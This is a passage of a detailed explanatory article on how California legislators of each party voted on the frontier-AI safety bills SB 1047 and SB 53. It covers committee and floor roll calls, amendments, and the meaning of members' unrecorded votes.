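# How Democrats and Republicans voted on California's SB 1047 and SB 53

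## The two bills and the legislature that voted on them

SB 1047 and SB 53 are California Senate bills on catastrophic risk from the largest and most powerful AI systems, known as frontier models. State Senator Scott Wiener, a Democrat from San Francisco, wrote both. The legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom, also a Democrat, vetoed it. In September 2025 the legislature passed SB 53, a much narrower bill, and Newsom signed it.

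Democrats held more than two thirds of the seats in both chambers throughout, so neither bill depended on Republican votes. California publishes whether and how each member voted, both in committee and on the floor. Together, the two bills produced 21 roll calls, which are votes where the clerk records each member's position by name. Tallies are usually written as ayes–noes–no vote recorded. The Assembly's 48–16–15 on SB 1047 means that 48 members voted for the bill, 16 voted against it and 15 did not vote, whether present or absent.

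### From SB 1047 to SB 53

SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, would have imposed duties on developers before they began training very large models. In June 2024 the bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations at a cost above $100 million. *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for that month's hearing, said that no such model was yet known. By the time the bill passed, it also covered companies that spent $10 million modifying one, as Andrews reported in *California awaits fate of legislature-approved AI safety bill*. The official digest of the final text, which appears in CalMatters' *SB 1047* (2024), lists the duties. A developer would have had to write a safety and security protocol and be able to carry out a prompt "full shutdown". It could not have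 released a model if there was an unreasonable risk that the model would cause or materially enable a "critical harm". It would also have had to report safety incidents to the state Attorney General and, from 2026, hire an outside auditor every year. The bill would also have protected employees who reported violations.

The June analysis explains the two quoted terms. A full shutdown meant stopping the training run, the model and any derivatives the developer itself controlled, but not copies that other people had downloaded. Critical harms included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. They also included harm on that scale from a model acting on its own in a way that would be a serious or violent felony if a human did it.

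The bill let the Attorney General sue and, under the June text, ask a court for damages, an injunction or a shutdown order, but only after harm or an imminent threat to public safety. Civil penalties could reach 10 percent of the cost of developing the model, excluding labor, for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones. Wiener softened the bill in August after advice from industry. The amendments kept the Attorney General's power to sue but, according to Bustamante (2024) in *California Governor vetoes AI safety bill*, removed a proposed state regulator, the Frontier Model Division, and the penalty for perjury.

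Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He objected, as Bustamante quotes him, that the bill did not consider whether a system was used in a high-risk setting or for critical decisions, and applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" as long as the system was large. The same month he convened the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Jennifer Tour Chayes of UC Berkeley. The group published its final report on 17 June 2025. Senator Scott Wiener's office, in *What They Are Saying*, summarized it as a "trust, but verify" framework that endorsed no particular bill. Wiener had introduced SB 53 in January 2025, and the Senate had first passed it in May.

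SB 53 is mainly a disclosure law. Its heaviest duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. These companies must write, publish and follow a framework that describes how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the staff analysis of the final text, defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. The law sets no standard for how good the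 framework must be. Every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, must also publish a short report with each new model. It must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law also gives whistleblower protection to employees whose job is to assess or manage these risks.

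SB 53 imposes lighter requirements than SB 1047 did. It has no shutdown requirement, no mandatory audit and no rule against releasing a dangerous model. The maximum civil penalty is $1 million, and Wiener's office stressed that the bill creates no new liability for harms that AI systems cause. SB 53 kept SB 1047's computing threshold of 10^26 operations, so it still covers models based on their size, which Newsom had objected to. Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047.

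Lobbying also shifted, though less than one might expect. The California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet, a trade association, opposed SB 1047 outright in June 2024. By September 2025 both had moved to "oppose unless amended" on SB 53, while the Chamber of Progress, another industry group, opposed both bills. Anthropic, one of the companies SB 53 would regulate, supported it. A legislator who voted against SB 1047 and for SB 53 need not have changed their mind, because SB 53 required much less.

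### The route of a Senate bill

A senator's bill has to pass the Senate, then the Assembly, and then usually the Senate again. The Senate Rules Committee first assigns it to policy committees, which deal with its substance. Both of Wiener's bills went to Judiciary and Governmental Organization, in opposite orders. A policy committee can pass a bill as it stands or "as amended", so it can bargain over the text before approving it.

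The Appropriations Committee next reviews a bill's cost. It places costly bills on a list called the suspense file, then releases some and stops the rest in a single session. SB 313, a 2023 proposal for a state Office of Artificial Intelligence, was stopped there and never reached the floor, according to the committee material on the CalMatters page. SB 1047 spent ten days on the Senate's suspense file in May 2024, and SB 53 spent about a month there the following spring. After release, a bill goes to the floor for second reading, when the chamber adopts any committee amendments, and then for third reading, when all the senators vote on whether to pass it.

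The Assembly then repeats the process. Both bills went through its Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, its Judiciary Committee and its own Appropriations suspense file before they reached the floor. An Assembly member has to present a senator's bill there. Steve Bennett presented SB 1047, and Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the privacy committee, presented SB 53. SB 53 has one more roll call than SB 1047 because the Assembly amended it on the floor on 5 September 2025 and sent it back to the privacy committee, which voted on it again six days later.

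Because the Assembly had changed both bills, the Senate had to vote again on whether to accept the changes, a step called concurrence. Senators therefore voted on each bill twice on the floor, each time on a different text. SB 1047 included the Frontier Model Division when it passed the Senate in May 2024, but not when it came back in August. The Senate's May 2025 vote on SB 53 also came before the Assembly narrowed that bill. The Assembly's third-reading votes and the Senate's concurrence votes are therefore the ones that show what members thought of the text that reached the governor.

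After that the bill goes to the governor, who can sign or veto it. Overriding a veto takes two thirds of each chamber.

### Seats, thresholds and a change of party

An ordinary bill needs 41 votes in the 80-seat Assembly and 21 in the 40-seat Senate. These are majorities of all seats, including empty ones, rather than of the members who vote. The Assembly prints its threshold in its daily agenda. For example, "Vote required: 41" appears beside a bill on county roads in the California State Assembly's *Senate Second Reading File* (2025). Only 64 Assembly members voted aye or no on SB 1047, but the bill still needed 41 votes, not 33. It got 48, seven more than required, and passed the Senate with nine more than required. SB 53 passed the Assembly with 18 more votes than required and the Senate with eight more.

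Party percentages depend on how many members each party had on the day of the vote. When the Assembly voted on SB 1047 on 28 August 2024, it had 62 Democrats, 17 Republicans and one vacant seat. The California State Assembly's *Assembly Daily Journal* (2024), the chamber's official record, lists 77 members who answered the quorum call that morning and two more, Sabrina Cervantes and Liz Ortega, who were out sick, for a total of 79. The SB 1047 tally of 48–16, with 15 members not voting, also adds up to 79. The journal does not give members' parties, but 17 of the 79 were Republicans, which leaves 62 Democrats. When the Assembly voted on SB 53 on 12 September 2025, it had 60 Democrats and 20 Republicans. The tally of 59–7–14 adds up to 80, so every seat was filled.

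The Senate's party totals changed between its two floor votes on SB 1047, on 21 May and 29 August 2024, because one senator switched parties. Marie Alvarado-Gil was elected as a Democrat in 2022 in a district that includes parts of the Central Valley and the Sierra Nevada foothills. On 8 August 2024 she announced that she was joining the Republicans. The Associated Press, in *California lawmaker switches party, criticizes Democratic leadership* (2024), quoted her as saying of her time in the Senate, "I have not recognized the party that I belong to." The Senate had 32 Democrats and eight Republicans at the first vote and 31 Democrats and nine Republicans at the second. KSFO's *Democratic State Senator from California's Central Valley Switches Parties* (2024) confirms the figure of 31 Democrats.

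Alvarado-Gil was still a Democrat in May 2024 and should be counted as one in votes from that month. Databases that apply a legislator's latest party to every past vote will list her as a Republican. Misclassifying one of the 40 senators can noticeably affect the Republican percentage because the group was so small. One vote is worth 11 percentage points among nine Republicans, compared with about three among 31 Democrats.

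The Democrats then lost one more Senate seat in the 2024 election. The California State Senate's *Senate Daily File* (2025), the agenda for 28 May 2025, lists 30 Democrats and 10 Republicans, with Alvarado-Gil among the Republicans. The Senate first voted on SB 53 that day, and the party balance was the same at concurrence in September, when the tally of 29–8–3 again accounted for all 40 seats.

Democrats held 77.5 percent of the seats in each chamber at the final votes on SB 1047 in August 2024, and 75 percent at those on SB 53 a year later. In 2024 they could have lost the votes of 21 Democratic Assembly members and 10 Democratic senators and still passed a bill without Republican votes. In 2025 they could have lost 19 in the Assembly and nine in the Senate.

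Democrats held similar majorities on the committees. They filled five of the seven seats on Senate Appropriations in May 2024, according to Open States' *Vote on SB 1047* (2024). They were also 11 of the 16 members listed in the Governmental Organization vote in April 2024, according to LegiScan's *Roll Call* (2024).

### Every roll call on both bills

The vote totals for SB 53 come from LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). The totals for SB 1047 come from LegiScan's *Votes* (2024) up to July 2024 and from FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) after that. Neither bill's history includes a tally for its placement on the Assembly's suspense file, so the table omits that step.

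FastDemocracy gives only a tally of 11–3 for the Assembly Appropriations vote on SB 1047. Open States' *Vote on SB 1170* (2024) lists 15 members for a vote on another bill the same day, apparently in the same committee, so one member probably has no vote recorded on SB 1047. The one missing vote in the Senate's concurrence in SB 1047 is the difference between the Senate's 40 seats and the 39 votes. For the privacy committee's vote on SB 53 on 16 July 2025, LegiScan's roll call has 10 ayes, but its bill history has nine. Ten is the better figure because the committee's own analysis in September also gave it. LegiScan lists the Senate's concurrence in SB 53 twice, under 12 and 13 September, but there was only one vote.

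| Stage | SB 1047 (2024) | SB 53 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Senate Judiciary | 9–0–2 (2 Apr) | 13–0–0 (8 Apr) |
| Senate Governmental Organization | 11–0–5 (23 Apr) | 13–0–2 (25 Mar) |
| Senate Appropriations, onto suspense file | 7–0–0 (6 May) | 6–0–1 (21 Apr) |
| Senate Appropriations, release | 5–0–2 (16 May) | 6–0–1 (23 May) |
| Senate third reading | 32–1–7 (21 May) | 37–0–3 (28 May) |
| Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection | 8–0–3 (18 Jun) | 10–0–5 (16 Jul) |
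| Assembly Judiciary | 9–1–2 (2 Jul) | 12–0–0 (1 Jul) |
| Assembly Appropriations, release | 11–3–1, last figure inferred (15 Aug) | 11–1–3 (29 Aug) |
| Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection, second vote | none | 12–1–2 (11 Sep) |
| **Assembly third reading** | **48–16–15 (28 Aug)** | **59–7–14 (12 Sep)** |
| **Senate concurrence** | **30–9–1 (29 Aug)** | **29–8–3 (13 Sep)** |

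## What it means when a member casts no vote

Across the 21 roll calls on SB 1047 and SB 53, members voted no 47 times and cast no vote 72 times. The entry "no vote recorded" (NVR) covers both members who were away and those who chose not to vote. Any account of who opposed the bills therefore depends on how one interprets the NVRs.

### How each chamber takes a vote

In the Senate, the secretary reads the roll aloud and senators vote by answering, so a senator withholds a vote by staying silent. Assembly members vote electronically on the floor. Each desk has a green button for aye and a red button for no, but no button for abstaining. When debate ends, the presiding officer has the clerk open the roll, asks members to vote (usually three times), has the clerk close the roll and then announces the tally.

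A member who is short of votes can move a call of the Assembly before the result is announced. The Sergeant at Arms then closes the doors and goes to fetch absent members, while the chamber moves on to other bills and leaves the vote pending. The California State Assembly's journal has an example from 12 September 2025, the night of the SB 53 vote. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan moved a call at 10:11 p.m. on SB 295, a bill about pricing algorithms, and presented SB 53 while that vote was pending. She lifted the call at 1:10 a.m. SB 295 then failed 13–24, with 43 members not voting. Forty-two of those were Democrats, though some may not have voted because they saw that the bill was already lost.

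Members can also change the record after the announcement, as long as the result stays the same. If a member switches a vote, the journal prints a notice that begins "By unanimous consent, the following vote change was permitted". That night Stan Ellis went from no to aye on a geothermal energy bill, and at least a dozen ayes became "Not Voting". An NVR can therefore mean that a member voted and then withdrew the vote. When a member who had not voted adds an aye or a no, the journal prints the larger total without a notice. It does not list the non-voters, so a reader has to identify them by subtracting the ayes and noes from the full membership.

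### The effect of a no without the record of one

The Assembly's threshold is 41 ayes no matter how many members vote, so not voting hurts a bill as much as voting no. CalMatters (2024) reported that the legislature makes no exception for absences, even excused ones.

A few hours after SB 53 passed, the Assembly voted 34–27 in favor of accepting the Senate's amendments to AB 1231, a criminal procedure bill. The bill failed because it needed 41 votes. Eighteen Democrats and one Republican cast no vote, and yes votes from any seven of them would have been enough.

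A bill can fail in committee without any no votes if enough members don't vote. CBS News' *Using new AI, grieving moms discover California lawmakers killed popular fentanyl bill* describes one such case, SB 44, from 2023. The bill would have required judges to warn convicted fentanyl dealers that they could face a murder charge if they dealt again and someone died. It had 22 cosponsors from both parties, but it died in the Senate Public Safety Committee when four Democrats, including Wiener, didn't vote.

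The same year, Reggie Jones-Sawyer, the chair of the Assembly's public safety committee, voted no on a bill to lengthen sentences for fentanyl dealers. The committee's five other Democrats killed the bill by not voting, and seconds later he withdrew his no vote. In 2024, a bill to ban nondisclosure agreements in legislative negotiations failed in committee although only one Democrat voted against it. Five others did not vote, according to CalMatters (2024).

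Reporters have counted at least 15 bills that died this way in 2023, at least 17 in the first five months of 2024 (KPBS, 2024), and at least 22 in 2025 (CalMatters, reprinted by Livermore Vine). Because the 2024 count covers only part of the year, the three figures do not establish a trend.

### How often members hold back, and why

The best data come from Digital Democracy, a database that CalMatters built from the legislature's bill-tracking site. CalMatters (2024) analyzed more than a million committee and floor votes that the legislators then in office had cast since 2017, excluding routine resolutions. On average, Republicans voted no about 21 percent of the time and had no vote recorded about 12 percent of the time. Democrats voted no under 1 percent of the time and had no vote recorded 4.5 percent of the time.

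Republicans thus have more NVRs, but an NVR is more informative when the member is a Democrat. When members do not vote for a bill, the entry is an NVR more than four-fifths of the time for Democrats and slightly more than a third of the time for Republicans. These rates overstate deliberate abstention in both parties because the database does not distinguish it from ordinary absence. Even so, counting only noes would miss most of whatever dissent there is among Democrats.

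Later figures are consistent with this. Democrats cast "no" votes less than 0.5 percent of the time in 2024, according to the Santa Barbara Independent. In 2025 they voted "aye" 95 percent of the time on average, according to a CalMatters analysis carried by LAist.

Members vary widely in how often they have no vote recorded (NVR). Mike Fong, a Democrat who had cast more than 6,000 votes since 2022, had 25 NVRs and had never voted no. Eduardo Garcia, also a Democrat, had more than 2,000 NVRs since 2017. Bill Essayli, a Republican, had the highest rate in the legislature, at 23 percent.

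Essayli told CalMatters, "Not voting is a polite 'no'", and said he voted no only on bills on which he wanted to make a strong political statement. He said Democrats punished members of either party for voting no. He cited Jasmeet Bains, a Democrat who briefly lost a committee assignment after casting her party's only no vote on Newsom's bill to tax windfall profits from gasoline.

James Gallagher, then the Assembly's Republican leader, gave a different explanation. He said Democrats write the bills without Republicans, so his members may like a bill's goal but be uncomfortable voting for language they cannot change. Gallagher had 1,708 NVRs himself, and he is among the 14 members with no vote on SB 53. He also said he would support a rule making members declare an abstention, so that the public could tell it from an absence.

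Democratic leaders declined to discuss the practice, so Democrats' reasons for it come mostly from people who have left the legislature. Mike Gatto, a former Democratic Assembly member, said some colleagues did not want to annoy a bill's author, some feared that an activist group or an opponent would use the vote against them, and some were holding out for a favor. He thought the habit cowardly, because a member could claim years later to have been in the bathroom. Former lawmakers and Capitol insiders quoted in the LAist story added that wealthy lobbying groups have come to expect Democrats to "hold off" when they will not vote aye. Thad Kousser, a political scientist at UC San Diego who once worked for the legislature, told KPBS that politicians think a missing vote is harder to use in a campaign ad than a no, a view he considers shortsighted.

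Essayli describes an NVR as a mild no, while Gallagher says it can come from a member who nearly voted aye. Both kinds of motive were plausible for SB 1047 and SB 53, since business groups were lobbying against the bills and many members said they supported some safeguards. Counting the NVRs as opposition would therefore be a mistake, but so would leaving them out, because every one of these members either declined to help pass the bill or was absent.

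### How 45–7 became 59–7

The Assembly's journal gives the Assembly vote on SB 53 as 59–7. The California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis prepared for senators before their final vote, gives it as 45–7 and adds "Roll call vote not available".

The difference comes from votes added after the result was announced. *Assembly Floor* (2025), CalMatters' transcript of the session, shows the presiding officer, Josh Lowenthal, closing the roll on SB 53 and announcing "Ayes 45, noes seven". The Senate's analysts evidently had that count, and the journal has the final one. Other tallies that day also grew between the announcement and the journal. The table lists some of them in the order the Assembly took the votes. The last two columns show how many of the 80 members had no vote recorded at the announcement and in the journal.

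| Measure | Announced | Journal | No vote at the close | No vote in the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 855, state armories | 61–0 | 80–0 | 19 | 0 |
| SB 57, data centers and electricity | 46–14 | 57–18 | 20 | 5 |
| SB 63, Bay Area transit tax | 41–19 | 46–20 | 20 | 14 |
| SB 451, gambling | 58–0 | 79–0 | 22 | 1 |
| **SB 53, frontier AI** | **45–7** | **59–7** | **28** | **14** |
| AB 531, geothermal energy | 51–5 | 69–4 | 24 | 7 |
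| AB 630, abandoned vehicles | 65–0 | 76–0 | 15 | 4 |

The journal does not mark which of the 59 ayes came late, so the explanation is inferred from this pattern. Other explanations for the gap seem unlikely. A transcript error is unlikely because the Senate analysis has the same numbers. No one switched sides, since the journal records no vote change for SB 53, so the seven members who had voted no when the roll closed must be the seven the journal lists. That leaves 28 members who had not voted when Lowenthal announced the result. Fourteen later added an aye, and the other 14 never voted.

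SB 1047 had gone through the same process a year earlier. LAist's *California's big AI regulation bill will likely head to Gov. Gavin Newsom's desk*, published on the day of the vote, reported that the Assembly had passed it 41–9, but the official result is 48–16. The floor transcript from CalMatters confirms the early figure and suggests that the vote was closer than the official result implies. Bennett told members during the debate that he believed it was close. Jim Wood, who was presiding, then asked members eight times to vote before he closed the roll at 41, the minimum needed to pass the bill.

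That number is limited evidence of the bill's support, because a presiding officer who is waiting for the 41st aye may close the roll when it arrives, even if more members are about to vote aye. Later the same afternoon, Wood closed the roll on AB 1780, a bill against legacy admissions at universities, at 41–0. Still, SB 1047 did not yet have its seven-vote margin when it passed.

All 14 late votes on SB 53 were ayes, while late voting on SB 1047 raised the ayes and the noes by seven each. Unless some members switched sides, seven of the 16 noes on SB 1047 came from members who voted no only after the bill had passed. Those noes are good evidence of the position a member wanted on the record, but weaker evidence that the member tried to defeat the bill.

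### Telling absence from abstention

All 80 Assembly members answered the afternoon quorum call on the day of the SB 53 vote, and Lowenthal told the chamber that there were no absences. But the Assembly did not reach SB 53 until after 10 p.m., so the votes just before and after it are better evidence of who was still there. Of the 14 members with no vote on SB 53, all but Tina McKinnor, a Democrat, voted for SB 451, the gambling bill that came immediately before. All 14 voted for AB 630, two bills after SB 53, so it seems that none of them had left for the night.

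Members can add their votes after the roll closes, which limits what this can prove. The roll on SB 451 closed with 58 votes and the journal lists 79, so 21 members voted late. All 13 could have been among them, and could have been out of the room for both bills. AB 630 gives a firmer result because only 11 votes came late, raising its total from 65 to 76. All 14 members are among those 76, so at least three of them must have voted before the roll closed, shortly after the vote on SB 53. The journal doesn't show where the other 11 were at that minute.

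But members who missed the vote on SB 53 could add their votes afterwards, and 14 did. Thirteen of the members who left SB 53 blank have a recorded vote on SB 451, the bill just before it. Each of them either voted on SB 451 in time, and so was in the chamber just before SB 53 came up, or added a vote on SB 451 later and still left SB 53 blank. Some may have forgotten, on the last night of a session that ran far past midnight. But forgetfulness should affect neighboring bills about equally, and SB 451 ended with one blank, AB 630 with four and SB 53 with 14. So most of the blanks on SB 53 were probably deliberate.

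Fifteen members cast no vote on SB 1047. Two of them, Cervantes and Ortega, were out sick. The California State Assembly's journal for 28 August 2024 records that all 77 members present voted for SB 1150, a bill on marriage law, soon after noon. All 77 also voted on AB 81, a bill on Indian child welfare, after SB 1047 had passed. So none of the other 13 was away for the whole day.

This test is looser than the one for SB 53 because the two votes were much further apart, and a member could have left for a meeting in between. The number of members voting at the time doesn't settle the question either. Fifty had voted on SB 1047 when the roll closed, the same number as on the next bill, AB 2146, which drew no opposition. It was normal that afternoon for many members to be off the floor. But on many uncontested bills, the missing members later added their votes, bringing the total to 77, while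 SB 1047 stopped at 64. Most likely, two members were absent and 13 abstained, though this is less certain for any one of the 13 than for the group.

The Assembly had 14 NVRs on SB 53. If members had withheld votes at the average rates CalMatters found, an Assembly of 60 Democrats and 20 Republicans would have had about five. But SB 63, Wiener's transit tax bill, also ended the night with 14, and SB 48, a bill on discrimination in schools, had 22. Contested bills on the last night of a session seem to get many NVRs, whatever their subject.

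Of the 72 missing votes on the two bills, 29 were on the Assembly floor, 14 on the Senate floor and 29 in committees. Absence is a more likely explanation in committee because members often have two hearings at once. A committee may also vote on only a handful of bills in a day, which leaves few other votes to help show whether a member was present. A missing committee vote is therefore weak evidence of what a member thought, unless the member explained it or later voted on the same bill on the floor.

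## The votes on SB 1047 in 2024

The legislature took ten roll calls on SB 1047 between 2 April and 29 August 2024. Members cast 30 no votes, 28 of them between 15 and 29 August. Before then, members who did not support the bill, most of them Republicans, almost always had no vote recorded.

FastDemocracy lists ten amended versions of SB 1047, five before the bill first passed the Senate and five after. The table shows the latest version in print at each vote and how each party voted. Most committees passed the bill "as amended", so their members also approved changes that first appeared in the next version. Three rows show only a total because LegiScan and FastDemocracy list those votes without names.

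| Vote | Version in print | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senate Judiciary, 2 Apr | 20 Mar | 9–0–0 | 0–0–2 |
| Senate Governmental Organization, 23 Apr | 16 Apr | 9–0–2 (LegiScan's labels) | 2–0–3 (LegiScan's labels) |
| Senate Appropriations, onto suspense file, 6 May | 30 Apr | 5–0–0 | 2–0–0 |
| Senate Appropriations, release, 16 May | 30 Apr | 5–0–0 | 0–0–2 |
| Senate floor, 21 May | 16 May | total 32–1–7 | |
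| Assembly Privacy, 18 Jun | 5 Jun | 8–0–0 | 0–0–3 |
| Assembly Judiciary, 2 Jul | 20 Jun | total 9–1–2 | |
| Assembly Appropriations, 15 Aug | 3 Jul | total 11–3–1 | |
| **Assembly floor, 28 Aug** | 22 Aug | **46–7–9** | **2–9–6** |
| **Senate concurrence, 29 Aug** | 22 Aug | **29–1–1** | **1–8–0** |

### The Senate in April and May

The Senate Judiciary Committee voted first, and all nine of its Democrats voted aye: Tom Umberg (the chair), Ben Allen, Angelique Ashby, Anna Caballero, María Elena Durazo, John Laird, Dave Min, Henry Stern and Aisha Wahab. The two Republicans, Roger Niello and Scott Wilk, did not vote, according to Open States. The Judiciary Committee's official tally sheet, *Senate Committee Roll Calls* (2024), records the motion as one to pass the bill with amendments and send it to the Governmental Organization Committee.

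The staff analysis for that hearing, which CalMatters reproduces, lists nine opponents, all business or industry associations, including the California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet. It also lists 41 supporters, mostly AI safety groups and small technology companies. The Chamber of Progress argued that the bill would entrench the largest developers. A coalition of trade associations objected that federal agencies were already writing testing guidelines for large models, and that California's rules could conflict with them. Senators therefore had the industry's main objections four months before the first vote in which more than one member voted no.

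Three weeks later the Governmental Organization Committee passed the bill 11–0–5, and this time members of both parties abstained. LegiScan lists nine Democrats and two Republicans as voting aye, and two Democrats and three Republicans as not voting. One of the five listed as Republicans may be Marie Alvarado-Gil, who was still a Democrat in April, so at least one Republican voted for the bill and at least two did not vote.

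On 6 May all seven members of the Appropriations Committee, including both Republicans, voted to put the bill on the suspense file, a procedural step that does not indicate support. When the committee released the bill on 16 May, the vote split by party, as it had in Judiciary. According to Open States, the Democrats Ashby, Josh Becker, Steve Bradford, Caballero and Wahab voted aye, and the Republicans Brian Jones and Kelly Seyarto did not vote.

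The full Senate passed the bill on 21 May by 32–1, with seven abstentions. LegiScan's list of votes does not name the senator who voted no. The chamber then had 32 Democrats and eight Republicans, so every Democrat may have voted aye, with one Republican voting no and seven abstaining. The tally would also fit a more mixed vote like the one in the Governmental Organization Committee. The lone no very probably came from a Republican, because Republicans in this legislature vote no far more often than Democrats, but the rest of the split is less certain.

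### The Assembly committees in June and July

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection took up the bill on 18 June. All eight of its Democrats voted aye: Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the chair, Isaac Bryan, Jacqui Irwin, Josh Lowenthal, Liz Ortega, Chris Ward, Buffy Wicks and Lori Wilson. The three Republicans, Diane Dixon, Josh Hoover and Joe Patterson, did not vote, according to Open States.

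Across the four committee votes on the bill itself with a party breakdown, Republicans account for 10 of the 12 missing votes, or nine if one of those 10 was Alvarado-Gil's. None of those committees recorded a no vote.

The privacy committee amended the bill heavily before passing it, and mostly made it stricter. The earlier version had a "limited duty exemption", which let a developer avoid most of the bill's requirements by certifying that a model had no hazardous capabilities. The Chamber of Commerce complained that developers had to decide this before training began, when there was no model to test. In response, the committee removed the exemption, so every developer of a covered model would have to assess its risks. The committee's June analysis also lists mandatory outside audits from 2028. The earlier text had set up only a voluntary scheme for accrediting auditors.

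Several other changes closed gaps in the drafting. The bill had required developers to "refrain" from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk, and staff thought this might oblige them only to try. The amended text prohibited the release. A developer could also have avoided most of the duties by copying its own model onto different hardware and calling the copy a "derivative", so the committee made developers responsible for derivatives too. The bill had also excluded harms that would have been about as easy to cause without the model. Staff pointed out that this might exclude stabbings by a robot, because its maker could have used a knife instead. The new exemption covered only harms based on publicly available information.

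Opponents won some concessions. The amendments made clear that developers did not have to be able to shut down copies of a model outside their control, a possible requirement that had worried people who release models openly. The committee also put the proposed regulator, the Frontier Model Division, under a five-member board with one seat for industry and one for the open-source community. But it gave the division new power to change the computing threshold starting in 2027. Staff defended the amended bill, writing that "SB 1047's requirements are not onerous."

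The Assembly Judiciary Committee passed the bill 9–1–2 on 2 July. LegiScan does not name the member who voted no, but the same difference in voting habits means it was much more likely a Republican. Ash Kalra, the chair, allowed each side two main witnesses with about two minutes each, according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Judiciary* (2024). Other witnesses could give only their name, organization and position.

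The version printed the next day rewrote the enforcement section, replacing a general civil penalty with a list of unlawful acts and allowing both the Attorney General and the state Labor Commissioner to sue. The whistleblower provisions now required developers to give employees an anonymous way to report concerns inside the company.

### The August amendments

The Assembly Appropriations Committee voted 11–3 on 15 August to release the bill, with one vote apparently missing. This was the first roll call with more than one no vote. FastDemocracy does not list members' names for it. THE Journal's *California AI Regulation Bill Moves to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (2024) reported that the committee had made significant changes and that the bill would go to the floor on 20 August.

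Those changes appeared in the version of 19 August. The official digest, on the CalMatters page, marks what was new:

| Subject | Version of 3 July | Version of 19 August |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator | Frontier Model Division, supervised by a board | Board only; the Government Operations Agency writes the regulations |
| Proof of compliance | Certification under penalty of perjury, sent to the division | Statement of compliance, sent to the Attorney General |
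| Who can sue | Attorney General or Labor Commissioner | Attorney General |
| Risk that bars release | The model "can cause or enable" a critical harm | The model "will cause or materially enable" a critical harm |
| Uses barred at that risk | Commercial or public use | Any use except training, evaluation or legal compliance |
| First outside audits | 2028 | 2026 |

The first four changes made the bill easier on developers, and the last two made it harder on them. According to the digest, the Attorney General could also see the full safety protocol and the auditor's report. On balance the changes weakened the bill, since a company no longer faced a dedicated regulator or a perjury charge. The Assembly amended it once more on 22 August, which pushed the final vote back to the last days of the session.

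Most of the noes therefore came after Wiener had softened the bill. Some members may have waited for the final text before taking a side. Dixon, Hoover and Joe Patterson, the three Republicans on the privacy committee, all abstained in June and voted no on the floor in August. The August amendments are an unlikely cause of the noes, unless members objected mainly to the earlier audits. Industry opposition alone does not explain the timing either, because the main trade associations had opposed the bill since March.

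### The Assembly floor, 28 August

The Assembly passed the bill 48 to 16, with 15 members not voting. The Assembly's journal lists the surnames of those who voted, but not their parties. Members missing from the list did not vote. The journal's "Mr. Speaker" is Robert Rivas, who voted aye, and "Rivas, L." is Luz Rivas, who voted no.

| | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Aye | 46: Addis, Aguiar-Curry, Alvarez, Arambula, Bauer-Kahan, Bennett, Berman, Bonta, Bryan, Calderon, Juan Carrillo, Connolly, Mike Fong, Friedman, Gabriel, Garcia, Gipson, Grayson, Haney, Hart, Holden, Jones-Sawyer, Kalra, Lee, Lowenthal, Maienschein, McKinnor, Muratsuchi, Pacheco, Papan, Pellerin, Ramos, Rendon, Reyes, Robert Rivas, Rubio, Santiago, Schiavo, Soria, Ting, Ward, Weber, Wicks, Wilson, Wood, Zbur | 2: Mathis, Waldron |
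| No | 7: Bains, Irwin, Low, McCarty, Petrie-Norris, Luz Rivas, Valencia | 9: Alanis, Davies, Dixon, Hoover, Jim Patterson, Joe Patterson, Sanchez, Ta, Wallis |
| No vote recorded | 9: Boerner, Wendy Carrillo, Cervantes, Jackson, Stephanie Nguyen, Ortega, Quirk-Silva, Rodriguez, Villapudua | 6: Chen, Megan Dahle, Essayli, Flora, Gallagher, Lackey |

About 74 percent of Democrats and 12 percent of Republicans voted aye. The 46 Democratic ayes in the final count were five more than the bill needed, so it would have passed without Republicans Devon Mathis and Marie Waldron. However, LAist and the Benton Institute's *California AI bill passes State Assembly, pushing AI fight to Newsom* reported that the roll closed with 41 ayes, the minimum needed to pass. If Mathis and Waldron were among those 41, only 39 Democrats had voted aye by then, and the bill needed both Republicans' votes. The journal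 does not show the order in which members voted.

It lists vote changes for several other bills that day but none for SB 1047, so nobody changed sides afterwards. Seven of the 16 noes therefore came from members who voted only after the bill had passed.

Of the nine Democrats with no vote, Sabrina Cervantes and Ortega were out sick, and Ortega had voted for the bill in June. The other seven abstained and another seven Democrats voted no, so 14 Democrats at the Capitol did not support the bill. All seven abstainers and the six Republicans who did not vote are recorded as voting for SB 1187, the housing bill taken immediately before SB 1047, and AB 2146, the product safety bill taken immediately after. They may have added some of those votes late, but they were available to vote on both bills and did not add a vote on SB 1047.

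Stephanie Nguyen's abstention is the hardest to attribute to absence, because she was presiding when SB 1047 was called. According to the journal, she took the chair at 3:33 p.m., just before the bill came up, and Jim Wood took it back at 3:48.

### The members who broke with their party

A roll call doesn't record why members voted as they did, but the other votes in that day's journal help show how unusual each vote was. On at least ten other bills, most of the Republicans who voted were opposed, as they were on SB 1047. These bills covered subjects such as aviation, libraries, food labels, housing and tenancy.

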